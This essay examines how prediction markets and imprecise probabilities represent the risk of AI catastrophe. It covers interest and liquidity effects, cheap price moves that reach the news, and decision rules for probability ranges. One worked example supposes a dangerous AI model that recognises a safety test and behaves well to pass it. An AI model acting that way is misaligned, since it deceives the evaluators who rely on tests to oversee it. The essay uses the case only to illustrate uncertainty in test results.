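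At prices between about 6% and 45%, this person would gain from neither buying nor selling. The gap comes entirely from interest. The person's belief is a definite 10%, not the indefinite belief that some theories of probability define by such a gap between buying and selling prices. A price of 30% could last for years, even if most of those watching thought it was three times what it should be.

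Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. In December 2026 Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. If the rate lasted ten years and the contract's price stayed roughly constant, the no-trade range in the example would shrink to about 8% to 26%. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so nobody can count on it for a decade.

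As of March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on only 13 listed markets. These covered American elections, foreign leaders and the war in Ukraine, and none was about AI. Manifold users can't put mana in a savings account, but mana tied up in one question isn't available for the next.

The calculation assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end. Someone who expects the price to fall within a month can sell now and buy back later, so interest matters less when a market is active. It matters most for long-dated questions that few people trade, which include most questions about AI catastrophe.

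### A contract on extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to its owner, because nobody would be left to collect. A trader who wants money and plans to hold the contract to the end should not pay even a cent for it, whether they put the risk at 0.01% or 90%.

One might expect sellers to push the price down to zero, but interest gets in the way again. Over ten years at 5%, $1 in savings grows to $1.63 if humanity survives. A No contract bought for 1 − p pays $1 in that same case. Buying No beats saving only if

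1 > 1.63 × (1 − p),

that is, if the price of Yes is above about 39%. The trader's credence doesn't appear in this formula, because both the savings and the No contract are worthless if humanity is gone. Any Yes price up to 39% could last, and no such price would distinguish a market full of optimists from a market full of pessimists.

People might still buy Yes in the hope of reselling it after alarming news. The price would then reflect guesses about what other traders will pay. It also doesn't help much for a sceptic to pay first and the worried person to repay with interest if the world survives, because that is a loan, which the worried person could get from a bank.

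Markets on less extreme catastrophes have a milder form of the same problem. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, most winners would be alive, but the exchange might not be operating and a dollar might not buy much. Traders who allow for that will pay less for Yes than the probability they assign to it. Markets on surveys, laws or test results avoid the problem, but their prices, like the 69% on Manifold, estimate the probability of a different event.

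### Measuring liquidity

A market is liquid if people can trade a good deal without moving the price much. The common measures are these:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid-ask spread | ask − bid | Cost of buying one contract and selling it straight back |
| Relative spread | (ask − bid) / midpoint | The same cost as a share of the price |
| Orders near the midpoint | Sum of price × contracts for orders within, say, 5 cents | Money currently waiting to trade |
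| Price impact, λ | Price change per net dollar of buying | How easily the price moves |
| Market depth | Chosen price change / λ | Money that goes with a move of that size |

Relative spreads are better for small risks. Quotes of 1 and 9 cents have the same 8-cent spread as quotes of 46 and 54 cents, but that spread is 160% of the midpoint for the first pair and 16% for the second.

A bid-ask spread can arise even if trading costs nothing, because the dealer posting the quotes may be trading with someone who knows more. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this in 1985. Suppose a competitive dealer starts with a 10% credence. One trader in five knows the answer, and the other four buy or sell at random with equal chances.

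1. If the answer is yes, the chance that the next trader buys is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. If it is no, the chance is 0.8/2 = 0.4.
2. After a purchase, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 14.3%. The dealer loses money on average by selling for less, so that is the ask.
3. After a sale, the probability is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 6.9%, which is the bid.

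The dealer has a precise probability in mind, yet quotes 6.9% and 14.3%. If half the traders knew the answer, the quotes would be 3.6% and 25%. So a wide spread can mean that few people care about a market, or that dealers fear a few traders who know a lot, and you can't tell which from the spread alone.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach) reports wider spreads on Polymarket for unlikely events. The median is about 400 basis points for prices between 40 and 60 cents, and 1,300 to 1,800 for prices below 10 cents. Dubach defines a basis point as a hundredth of a percentage point, which would make the second figure 13 to 18 cents. That would leave almost no room for a bid on a contract priced below 10 cents, so the spreads are probably percentages of the price. A 5-cent contract would then have a spread of a little under 1 cent.

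Exchanges can also pay people to narrow the spread. Under Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, people earn money for posting orders close to the midpoint. The narrower spread makes trading cheaper but doesn't mean that anyone has studied the question.

The order book shows how much money it would take to move the price. In Kalshi's example, buying every Yes contract offered at 74 cents would cost 5,010 × $0.74, or about $3,700. Using up the bids at 71 cents would mean buying 75,000 No contracts at 29 cents, for $21,750. Pushing the price down past its best quote therefore takes about six times as much money as pushing it up, and a single figure for "liquidity" would hide that difference. The book also leaves out some opinions, because someone who thinks the current price is about right has no reason to post an order. Hassoun points out that moderate beliefs often go unobserved when an order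 book is thin.

Total volume is the easiest figure to find and probably the most misunderstood. Manifold gives the example of a market where people have already traded 100,000 mana. Their shares are locked in, so a new trader can deal only with people who are willing to trade now. Volume can also be fake. whirligigbear (2026), in *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, cites an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume is wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or an accomplice.

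The usual measure of price impact, Kyle's lambda, comes from a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. In its simplest version a dealer sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets

new price = old price + λ × net buying, with λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ).

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the contract's eventual value, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of orders from traders without private information. Each order moves the price more when an informed trader has more to know, and less when more uninformed trading hides the informed trader's orders.

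In practice analysts estimate λ from past trades. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, fitted

price change = α + λ × (dollars bought − dollars sold) + error

for 11,898 tokens, the Yes and No sides of markets. They needed to know who started each trade, and *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) warns that Polymarket's public order-book feed doesn't reveal this reliably, so they read the trades from the blockchain. The effect was clear enough to measure for 43% of tokens. Among those, the median five-point move went with $21,773 of net buying, which makes λ about 0.23 percentage points per $1,000. In technology markets, where one would expect to find most questions about AI, the median was only $8,144, compared with $110,183 in sports.

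A trader who spends $8,144 gets contracts in return and may sell them again, so these amounts are not the cost of manipulating a market. They are also based on the assumption that every dollar moves the price equally. A five-point move is a larger relative change when the price is low. A rise from 1% to 6% is a sixfold increase in risk, while a rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of a tenth. For an AI catastrophe, it would be more useful to report how much money would double the price.

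### An automated market maker at low prices

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker for which that sum can be calculated exactly, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the price of Yes, as a guide by the prediction platform Desipoly gives it, is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The operator chooses b. A larger b makes the price harder to move, but the operator can lose up to b × ln 2 on a market that starts at 50%. Buying Yes until the price rises from p to p′ costs

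b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′)).

With the liquidity parameter b set to 100, moving the price from 5% to 10% costs 100 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about $5.40. Moving it from 50% to 55% costs about $10.50. A low price is very cheap to double, and moving it from 0.5% to 1% costs only about 50 cents.

Reversing the move is much harder for a trader who owns no Yes contracts. To bring the price back from 10% to 5%, they have to buy No, which costs b × ln(p/p′), here 100 × ln 2, or $69.30. That buys 74.7 No contracts. If the true probability is 5%, the contracts pay $71 on average, for an expected profit of $1.70, or 2.4% of the outlay. A savings account paying 5% a year earns as much in six months, so few traders seeking a profit would make this trade on a question that settles in 2050.

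The amounts differ on an order book, but No contracts on unlikely events are also expensive there and can earn only a small profit. So if the market price of a long-dated AI risk looks too high, traders' failure to correct it is poor evidence that they agree with it.

### Greenland at 43%

On January 7, 2026, two CNN presenters discussed a Kalshi market that gave a 43% chance that Donald Trump would acquire part of Greenland. One called this a "very high chance", and the other said it meant that "a lot of people made bets". Legum's *How Kalshi infects the news* reports that about $24,000 of Yes purchases accompanied a rise from 30% to 39% between January 3 and 5, and that the price briefly reached 60% on January 4. Kalshi doesn't disclose how many people bet. It has a commercial arrangement with CNN under which, according to reports Legum cites, it pays the network to feature its odds.

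A small sum can be right to move a price if it follows real news, so the $24,000 doesn't prove that 43% was wrong. The spike to 60% is better evidence that the market was thin. The claim that many people had bet was a guess. CNN could have reported that the price was up from 30% a few days earlier and that roughly $24,000 of buying had accompanied most of the rise.

The Wall Street Journal published Polymarket charts the same month without volume or liquidity figures. Whirligigbear concedes that the newspaper did present the prices as traders' implied probabilities and mention that definitions were contested. One contract, on an American strike on Colombia by the end of the year, had a total volume of $135,696 since its launch. Whirligigbear, whose site may earn referral fees from Kalshi, thought a few thousand dollars could have temporarily moved the contract's price.

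Even large exchanges can have thin markets. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* reports that the two had together handled nearly $100 billion in trades, but that trading in contracts on financial and economic events was patchy and trades moved prices a lot. The number of people trading can also fall sharply. The Intercept (2025) quotes a count of roughly 400,000 users on Kalshi and 300,000 on Polymarket on the day after the 2024 American election. By the following June, daily users had fallen to about 30,000 on Kalshi and between 5,000 and 10,000 on Polymarket.

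Ibrahim and Zaki tried to measure how often sudden price moves reach the news. They found 44,976 moves of at least five points in 2024 and 2025 that came with a burst of one-sided trading. News outlets cited a market's odds about a third more often in the days after such a move than in its ordinary weeks. Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that some event may have caused both the trading and the coverage. In technology markets, the pattern wasn't consistent from one year to the next.

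Outlets cited only 1.4% of the moves within a week, and they rarely quoted the markets that were cheap to move. In the least prominent fifth, a five-point move came with $5,171 of trading and had a 0.55% chance of being cited; in the most prominent fifth, the figures were $56,927 and 6.93%. Dividing cost by chance gives roughly $0.7 million to $1 million per cited move across the fifths. That is an average over many attempts, but someone who wanted to move a single market that journalists already quote every day could spend much less, and would recover part of the money by selling the contracts.

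### Large traders and accuracy

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* recounts how one French trader bet $45 million on Polymarket that Trump would win the 2024 election, temporarily pushing up the odds. The trader was right, but at the time nobody could tell from the price alone how much of the increase came from one person's beliefs.

Limits on bets prevent this but may make prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares uncapped exchanges with PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850. In the last month of the campaign, the price for a Trump victory averaged 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 60% on the uncapped exchanges, while models based on polls gave 50% to 51%. Trump won, so the uncapped exchanges scored best. The paper's explanation is that heavy traders who set aside their politics can outweigh partisans, but only if the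 exchange lets them bet enough.

That is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. PredictIt's Brier score was 0.219, about the same as the (1 − 0.53)², or 0.221, that a constant forecast of 53% gets when the event happens. The comparison also appears to rest more or less on one election. If Trump had lost, the same prices would have counted in favor of the $850 limit.

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes the first large field experiment on manipulating these markets. If prices reflect only what traders know about the event, the effect of a random trade should soon disappear. Ibrahim and Zaki interpret the recent research as showing that deliberate trades can cause price changes that don't quickly reverse.

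*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines calibration using 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%, so events priced at 10% tended to happen less than 10% of the time. On Kalshi, large trades were associated with more of this distortion, which is evidence against assuming that larger trades make a price more reliable. Legum, describing what appears to be an earlier version of the study, quotes its author's theory that political markets attract traders with "strong, opposing convictions". The debate about AI risk also attracts such people, but too few questions about AI catastrophe have been settled to check for the same bias.

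Results for one kind of contract may not carry over to another. In its account of Clinton and Huang's study of four exchanges in 2024, Good Authority distinguishes bets on who will win an election from bets on niche events that are closer to entertainment.

### What to report, and what liquidity can't show

Ibrahim and Zaki recommend quoting odds as one would quote a source, giving the exchange, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume and a note if unusually one-sided trading had just moved the price. Whirligigbear adds the money available within 5 cents of the midpoint, averaged over 24 hours, and a comparison with other exchanges. For unlikely events, the bid and the ask should probably come first, since "traders bid 1 cent and ask 9" takes no longer to read than "traders see a 5% chance" and is much harder to misunderstand.

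Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* calls markets with more liquidity "typically more trustworthy". Liquidity does protect a price against a single large bet, but a deep market can still be wrong, because its traders may all share the same mistake. Depth also doesn't show how much evidence supports the price. Suppose someone with $10 million posts large orders to buy at 4 cents and sell at 6 cents in a market on an AI catastrophe by 2050. The bid-ask spread would be narrow and moving the price would take a lot of money, but the displayed 5% might reflect only that person's hunch.

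A survey has no order book, so none of these measures applies to it. But the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey might have been different if the 85% of researchers who didn't take part had replied. A market's $8,144 of depth and a survey's 15% response rate can't be converted to a common scale, so a chart that plots the two estimates side by side should give both figures.

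## Sets of probabilities instead of one

Surveys and markets reduce many people's views to one number. Some philosophers and statisticians argue that one number can misrepresent even one person's belief, because the evidence on some questions is too limited to support an exact credence. They represent such a belief by a set of probabilities, also called an imprecise probability.

### An urn with ninety marbles

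Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble. You choose between two bets, each paying $1, and then get a second choice.

| | Known chance | Unknown chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Red wins (1/3) | Blue wins (0 to 2/3) |
| Second choice | Blue or yellow wins (2/3) | Red or yellow wins (1/3 to 1) |

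Many people take the known chance both times. If they only want the best chance of winning, no single set of credences can explain both choices. Choosing red over blue implies that they think red is more probable than blue, but choosing "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow is in both bets.

A set of probabilities can explain both choices. The set contains every assignment that gives red 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3. In each row of the table, the bet with the known chance has the better worst case, so someone who cares about the worst case will choose it.

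The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this tendency to avoid unknown odds as robust, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people had thought. It also mentions a less flattering explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. People offered a bet in everyday life have reason to suspect that the other side knows more, and they may bring the same suspicion to the urn. The experiment doesn't settle whether people should avoid unknown odds.

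### Lower and upper values

A probability function gives every statement under discussion a probability, in a way that obeys the usual rules. A set of probabilities contains many such functions. For any statement A,

lower value of A = the smallest probability that any function in the set gives A,

upper value of A = the largest.

The lower value of A is 1 minus the upper value of "not A". If the risk of a disaster is between 1% and 20%, the chance of avoiding it is between 80% and 99%. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule revises each function in the set separately. The set is like a committee whose members each have an exact opinion and together represent one person's belief.

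The lower and upper values alone leave out some of the information in the set. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football fan who makes only three judgements: the home team is no more likely to win than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These put the chance of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. A bet that gains $1 on a win and loses $1 on a draw can't have a negative expected value for the fan, who considers a win at least as likely as a draw. Someone who knew only the three ranges would have to allow for a win at 1/3 and a draw at 1/2, and so for an expected loss of about 17 cents.

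Separate ranges for AI risks can also allow impossible combinations. If a report gives 1% to 20% for a catastrophe and 0.1% to 5% for extinction, the ranges allow a 5% chance of extinction with only a 1% chance of catastrophe, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a credence as a fair price, so someone who refuses to buy a $1 bet for 10 cents should be happy to sell it for 10 cents. The statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory in which the buying and selling prices can differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Walley reads the lower end of a probability range as the most you would pay for the bet, and the upper end as the least you would sell it for. Someone whose range for a disaster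 is 1% to 20% would pay up to 1 cent for a ticket worth $1 if it happens, and would sell such a ticket for 20 cents or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell.

The gap between lower and upper values resembles a market's bid-ask spread, and a forum post, *Imprecise Probability I*, calls it that. But a market can have a wide bid-ask spread even when everyone in it holds one exact probability. A bookmaker whose credence is exactly 10% still has to cover costs and make a profit. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (2019) describes a standard model of betting on horses in which the bookmaker multiplies the exact probability by 1 + δ, so a margin of 20% gives a selling price of 12 cents. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model also starts from an exact 10%, and quotes two prices only because some traders may be better informed.

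The bid-ask spread can also be narrow when individual traders are undecided. Suppose Ana would buy at 1 cent and sell at 20, while Ben would buy at 8 and sell at 30. The best bid is Ben's 8 cents and the best ask is Ana's 20, so the spread is 12 cents, narrower than either person's own gap. If a third trader with a credence of exactly 10% offers to buy at 9.9 cents and sell at 10.1, the spread falls to 0.2 cents, though Ana and Ben are as undecided as before. A bid-ask spread, whether wide or narrow, is therefore poor evidence of how definite anyone's belief is.

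### Acting on a range from 1% to 20%

Suppose the probability p of an AI disaster is between 1% and 20%, the loss would be 100, and a safeguard that costs 5 would remove the risk entirely. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 × p, which ranges from 1 to 20. This is less than the cost of the safeguard if p is below 5% and more if p is above 5%, so neither choice is better at every probability in the set.

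Several rules have been proposed for such cases, and they disagree:

| Rule | How it works | Result here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality | Rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set | Either choice is allowed |
| E-admissibility | Allows an option if it is the best one at some probability in the set | Either choice is allowed |
| Worst-case rule (gamma-maximin) | Picks the option with the best worst-case expected result | Buy the safeguard (5 against 20) |
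| A single credence of 10% | Picks the lowest expected cost | Buy the safeguard (5 against 10) |

The last two rules agree only because the safeguard is cheap. If it cost 15, someone with a credence of 10% would do nothing, while someone following the worst-case rule would still buy it. The worst-case rule uses only the upper end of the range here, so lowering the bottom from 1% to one in a million would not change the decision.

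A single probability is enough to decide whether to adopt the safeguard, but the choice of number can be arbitrary. The midpoint of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which favours the safeguard. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 4.8%, which favours doing nothing. Reporting either figure alone makes the decision for the reader without explaining why.

Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. They can differ when there are more. Suppose a half-measure costs 3 and halves the risk, so its expected cost is 3 + 50 × p.

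| Option | Expected cost at 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Half-measure | 3.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Full safeguard | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The half-measure beats the full safeguard when the risk is below 4%, and beats doing nothing when the risk is above 6%. Neither alternative is better at every probability, so maximality allows the half-measure. But it is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility rules it out. A good reason to prefer E-admissibility here is that tossing a coin to decide between the full safeguard and doing nothing has an expected cost of 2.5 + 50 × p, which is half a unit less than the half-measure's at every probability.

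Troffaes' example has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximality allows four of the bets and E-admissibility allows three. The worst-case rule picks one, a guaranteed payment that isn't the best bet at any probability in the range. Troffaes doesn't say which rule is best. With maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the set of probabilities can only reduce the number of permitted options, which seems right. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even for someone who knows nothing.

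### Why anyone would want a set

The main argument for sets is that a single credence doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and an untested coin that may be heavily biased would both get a credence of 50%. With sets, the first coin can get exactly 50% and the second a range from 0% to 100%.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) opposes this view but collects its best statements. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Isaac Levi, another philosopher, says an exact number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even after calm and careful thought. Walley regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. On their view, even a perfect reasoner with the same poor evidence would have no exact credence.

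Elga also gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to help estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and 54% seems no better than 18%. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is hard to estimate for somewhat similar reasons, although people have thought about it for longer.

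Sets also arise when exact numbers are available but nobody knows how they are connected. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail can be anywhere from zero to 10%. In general,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

This is the least controversial use of a set, because an analyst who writes "1%" has assumed independence without evidence. A set would have helped with the reactor study's common-cause failures, and the same approach applies to any risk model whose steps may be correlated.

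A weakness of the argument from evidence is that a wide range doesn't always mean little evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, the range may be wide despite plenty of evidence. Defenders of exact credences can also represent thin evidence without a range, by how easily a credence changes when new evidence arrives.

### Two bets that together can't lose

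Elga's objection is that no sensible rule connects a set of probabilities to action. Let H be any statement, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and suppose your range for it is 10% to 80%. You learn in advance that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average, so it is worth taking only if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, so it is worth taking only if p is above 40%. Your range runs from below 40% to above 60%, so maximality lets you refuse A and then refuse B. But taking both would earn you $5 for certain. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person who cares only about money would refuse both. Nobody with an exact credence would, since every p is below 60% or above 40%.

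A public agency that reviews proposals one at a time could make the same mistake. It might reject one programme that pays off only if AI progress is fast, and then another that pays off only if progress is slow, even though funding both would have guaranteed a gain.

Elga rejects several repairs. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then you might as well have an exact credence. Refusing A could narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, but then your opinion about the weather would change without any news about the weather. You could plan to accept B after refusing A, but B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not you were offered A, so Elga doesn't see why a past refusal should matter to someone who cares only about money.

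Part of Elga's argument turned out to be wrong. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. Someone who follows the rule and thinks ahead knows that after accepting A they would also accept B and gain $5 for certain, and that after refusing A they would refuse B and end up with nothing. So they accept A. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made the point independently, and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also replies to Elga.

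Others accept that refusing both bets can be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people could still have indefinite beliefs even if every decision rule for sets failed. If such failures ruled out indefinite beliefs, the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be compared. The point seems right about belief, but it does little to help an agency decide what to do. A practical answer is to judge related choices as a package. Refusing both bets then does worse than accepting both at every probability, so maximality rules it out.

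### When a test result widens the range

Learning something usually makes people more certain, but it can also turn an exact credence into a wide range, an effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about a statement X, so your range for it is 0% to 100%. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. Your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "X" on top.

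The coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so your belief in heads must now match your belief in X, which ranges from 0% to 100%. If "not X" had come up, the range would have been just as wide. White objects that if you know you will have this range tomorrow whatever happens, you should have it today. This objection relies on Reflection, the principle that present beliefs must match expected future ones. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of Joyce's account must either give a good reason to reject Reflection or admit that exact credences are rational in White's case.

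Dilation seems less strange in the example of a safety test. Suppose everyone agrees that a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model passes a test half the time. Nobody knows how often a dangerous model would pass. It might pass only 10% of the time if the test detects the danger, or 90% of the time if the model recognises the test and behaves well.

1. If the model passes and dangerous models rarely do, the risk falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.2%.
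2. If it passes and dangerous models usually do, the risk rises to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 16.7%.
3. If it fails, the same two figures come out the other way round.

Either result turns an exact 10% into a range from 2.2% to 16.7%. This widening is reasonable when a result matters but nobody knows how to interpret it. It also illustrates the usual reply to White, which is that a pass and a failure give the same range but different underlying sets. The sets differ because a member of the imaginary committee who is reassured by a pass would be alarmed by a failure.

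The practical problem is harder to explain away. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 and a safeguard costs 12. Before the test, the expected loss is exactly 10, so someone following the worst-case rule does nothing. After the test, whatever the result, the worst-case expected loss is 16.7, so they buy the safeguard. Knowing this in advance, they would pay up to 2 not to see the result. Elga's errata mention this problem, which is serious for anyone deciding which safety tests to run.

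### When evidence doesn't narrow the range

Evidence can also fail to narrow a set of probabilities, a problem called belief inertia. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so a probability that starts at 0% or 100% stays there. Every value in between is still the updated value of some probability in the set. A set that covers 0% to 100% therefore still covers 0% to 100% after any evidence short of proof. Taken literally, "it could be anything" describes such a set, so ordinary evidence can't change that belief.

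Narrower sets have a milder version of the problem. A discovery that raises every member's odds tenfold turns a range of 1% to 20% into 9.2% to 71.4%, which is much wider in percentage points. If it lowers them tenfold instead, the range becomes 0.1% to 2.4%. In both cases, the highest odds are about 25 times the lowest, as they were before the discovery. That ratio stays the same as long as the evidence is equally strong for every member.

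Walley accepts that a completely open set is useless for learning but thinks a nearly open one can give reasonable results. Another proposal is to drop members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a general problem that also affects less extreme sets. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

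Repeated observations can quickly narrow some sets of probabilities. Suppose each member of a set starts with the equivalent of ten imaginary days of observing a pump, and the members differ in how many of those days included a failure, from almost none to almost ten. Their probabilities of a failure tomorrow range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. After 90 real days with nine failures, the range shrinks to between about 9% and 19%. An AI catastrophe that prevents further observations offers no such series, so inertia is probably a bigger problem for AI risk than for most of the subjects that statisticians study.

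### How exact are the ends of the range?

If 10% is too exact, then "1% to 20%" seems twice as bad, because it gives two exact numbers. The evidence hardly shows that 20% belongs in the set and 21% doesn't. One could use a set of sets to make the boundaries vague, but those boundaries would need boundaries of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the practical answer that one should use the simplest model adequate for the task, as an engineer ignores the moon's gravity when aiming a cannon but not when predicting tides.

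In the safeguard example, the exact ends of the range often don't matter. Under maximality, both choices remain open as long as the range extends clearly above and below 5%, so moving the upper end from 20% to 30% doesn't change the result. A report can check whether a plausible change to either end would alter the recommendation. The worst-case rule needs more care, because its answer can change as soon as the upper end crosses the safeguard's cost.

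Another response is to give each probability in the set a weight and take the average. Equal weights on 1% and 20% give 10.5%. The result is a single number again, and it is open to the original complaint because the weights need as much justification as the credence did.

### Imprecision and the long-range future

The debate has become livelier since 2024, partly because people who want to reduce catastrophic risks disagree about whether their efforts help. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends indefinite beliefs with the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up. It could also come too early to help, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. After weighing all this, a person might find the case for a pause neither stronger nor weaker than the case against it, nor equally strong.

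DiGiovanni distinguishes an indefinite belief from an ordinary lack of confidence. Someone who believes the risk is 40% may report "35% to 45%" to sound less sure, but that is a choice about communication. An indefinite belief also responds differently to small pieces of evidence. Suppose you give some weight to an open letter for a pause, and the number of signatures rises from 34,000 to 40,000. This would lead you to favor a pause if you had considered the two sides exactly equal, but it may well not if you couldn't compare them. For the same reason, research that settles only some of the considerations may leave the overall verdict just as open.

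The usual complaint is that maximality then permits almost anything. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compared a charity that distributes malaria bed nets with one that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives affects population, resources and technology in ways that could help or harm the distant future. If all those effects count, some reasonable probabilities favour the first charity and others favour the second, so maximality allows a donor to choose either.

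DiGiovanni replies that the mistake is trying to add up every consequence for all time. Maximality still forbids walking blindly into traffic, because that is the worse choice under every plausible probability. When it permits several options, people can choose on other grounds, such as a duty to address atrocities happening now. This position is consistent, but many people working on AI risk justify their priorities by long-run consequences and would have to find another justification.

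Critics point out that superforecasters' exact estimates beat chance on geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni replies that some precision is useful there, but that nobody knows how far this record carries over to unprecedented events. The same limit applies to the rounding experiments. This reply doesn't show how wide the range for an AI catastrophe should be, and DiGiovanni leaves the detailed case for severe imprecision about the far future to later work.

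Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that nearly everyone accepts some imprecision and that only the amount is in dispute. Most people, for example, would find it silly if a friend put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Clifton's conclusion is a little hasty. Someone can find the eight digits silly because people can't measure their own beliefs that finely, without accepting that a perfect reasoner would lack an exact credence. Clifton and DiGiovanni also aren't independent sources, since DiGiovanni's essay draws on their earlier joint work.

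Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post about Elga's paper, agrees with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that uses imprecise probabilities to conclude that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. Elga's bets don't justify that dismissal, because they count against some decision rules but, as Elga has conceded, not against one important rule. A better reason to resist the argument would be evidence that the ranges for particular actions are narrow enough to decide between them.

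### Whose probabilities are in the set?

A report that gives "1% to 20%" as a set of probabilities has to identify whose belief it is. A single analyst may regard every figure in that range as compatible with the evidence and none as the best. Carlsmith's central estimate, which moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, may have been such a set or an exact credence that kept changing, and he would have to say which. A forecaster's range for a quantity, such as the cybercrime losses in LEAP, is different because one exact probability distribution is enough to produce it.

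The range of a panel's answers could be treated as the imprecise belief of the panel as a whole. Levi thought that sets represent a divided group better than an average does, and an average can misrepresent what everyone agrees on. Suppose two experts both think that two failures are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average probability of each failure is 1/2, so if the failures are independent, the probability of both is 1/4, or 25%. But averaging the experts' probabilities for both failures gives (1/9 + 4/9) / 2 = 5/18, or about 28%. The averaged probabilities therefore imply a connection between the failures that neither expert believes in. A set that keeps the two opinions separate preserves the experts' agreement that the failures are independent.

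But the members of a panel rarely share a single uncertain view. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the 22 final answers ran from 0.0001% to 55%. If the safeguard that costs 5 removed this risk, maximality would allow a body with that range to buy it or decline it. Yet every sceptic would have declined it, and the typical concerned participant would have bought it. Calling the panel "uncertain between 0.0001% and 55%" would misrepresent a disagreement between people with fairly definite views as an uncertainty that none of them reported.

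The range of a panel's answers also depends on the panel's size, because adding people can widen the gap between the lowest and highest answers but never narrow it, even if they bring useful evidence. Using the interquartile range avoids this, but it excludes up to half of the panel from the set without any argument that they are wrong. A narrow range is also weak evidence that the members' beliefs are definite. If everyone writes 10% because the form has room for only one number, the range has no width, though each of them might have preferred to answer "somewhere between 1% and 20%".

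Tournaments have a technical reason for asking for one number. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for sets of probabilities, meaning a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report exactly what they believe. The interval score doesn't solve this problem, because it compares a range with a quantity that eventually becomes known, and nobody ever observes the true probability of a one-off disaster.

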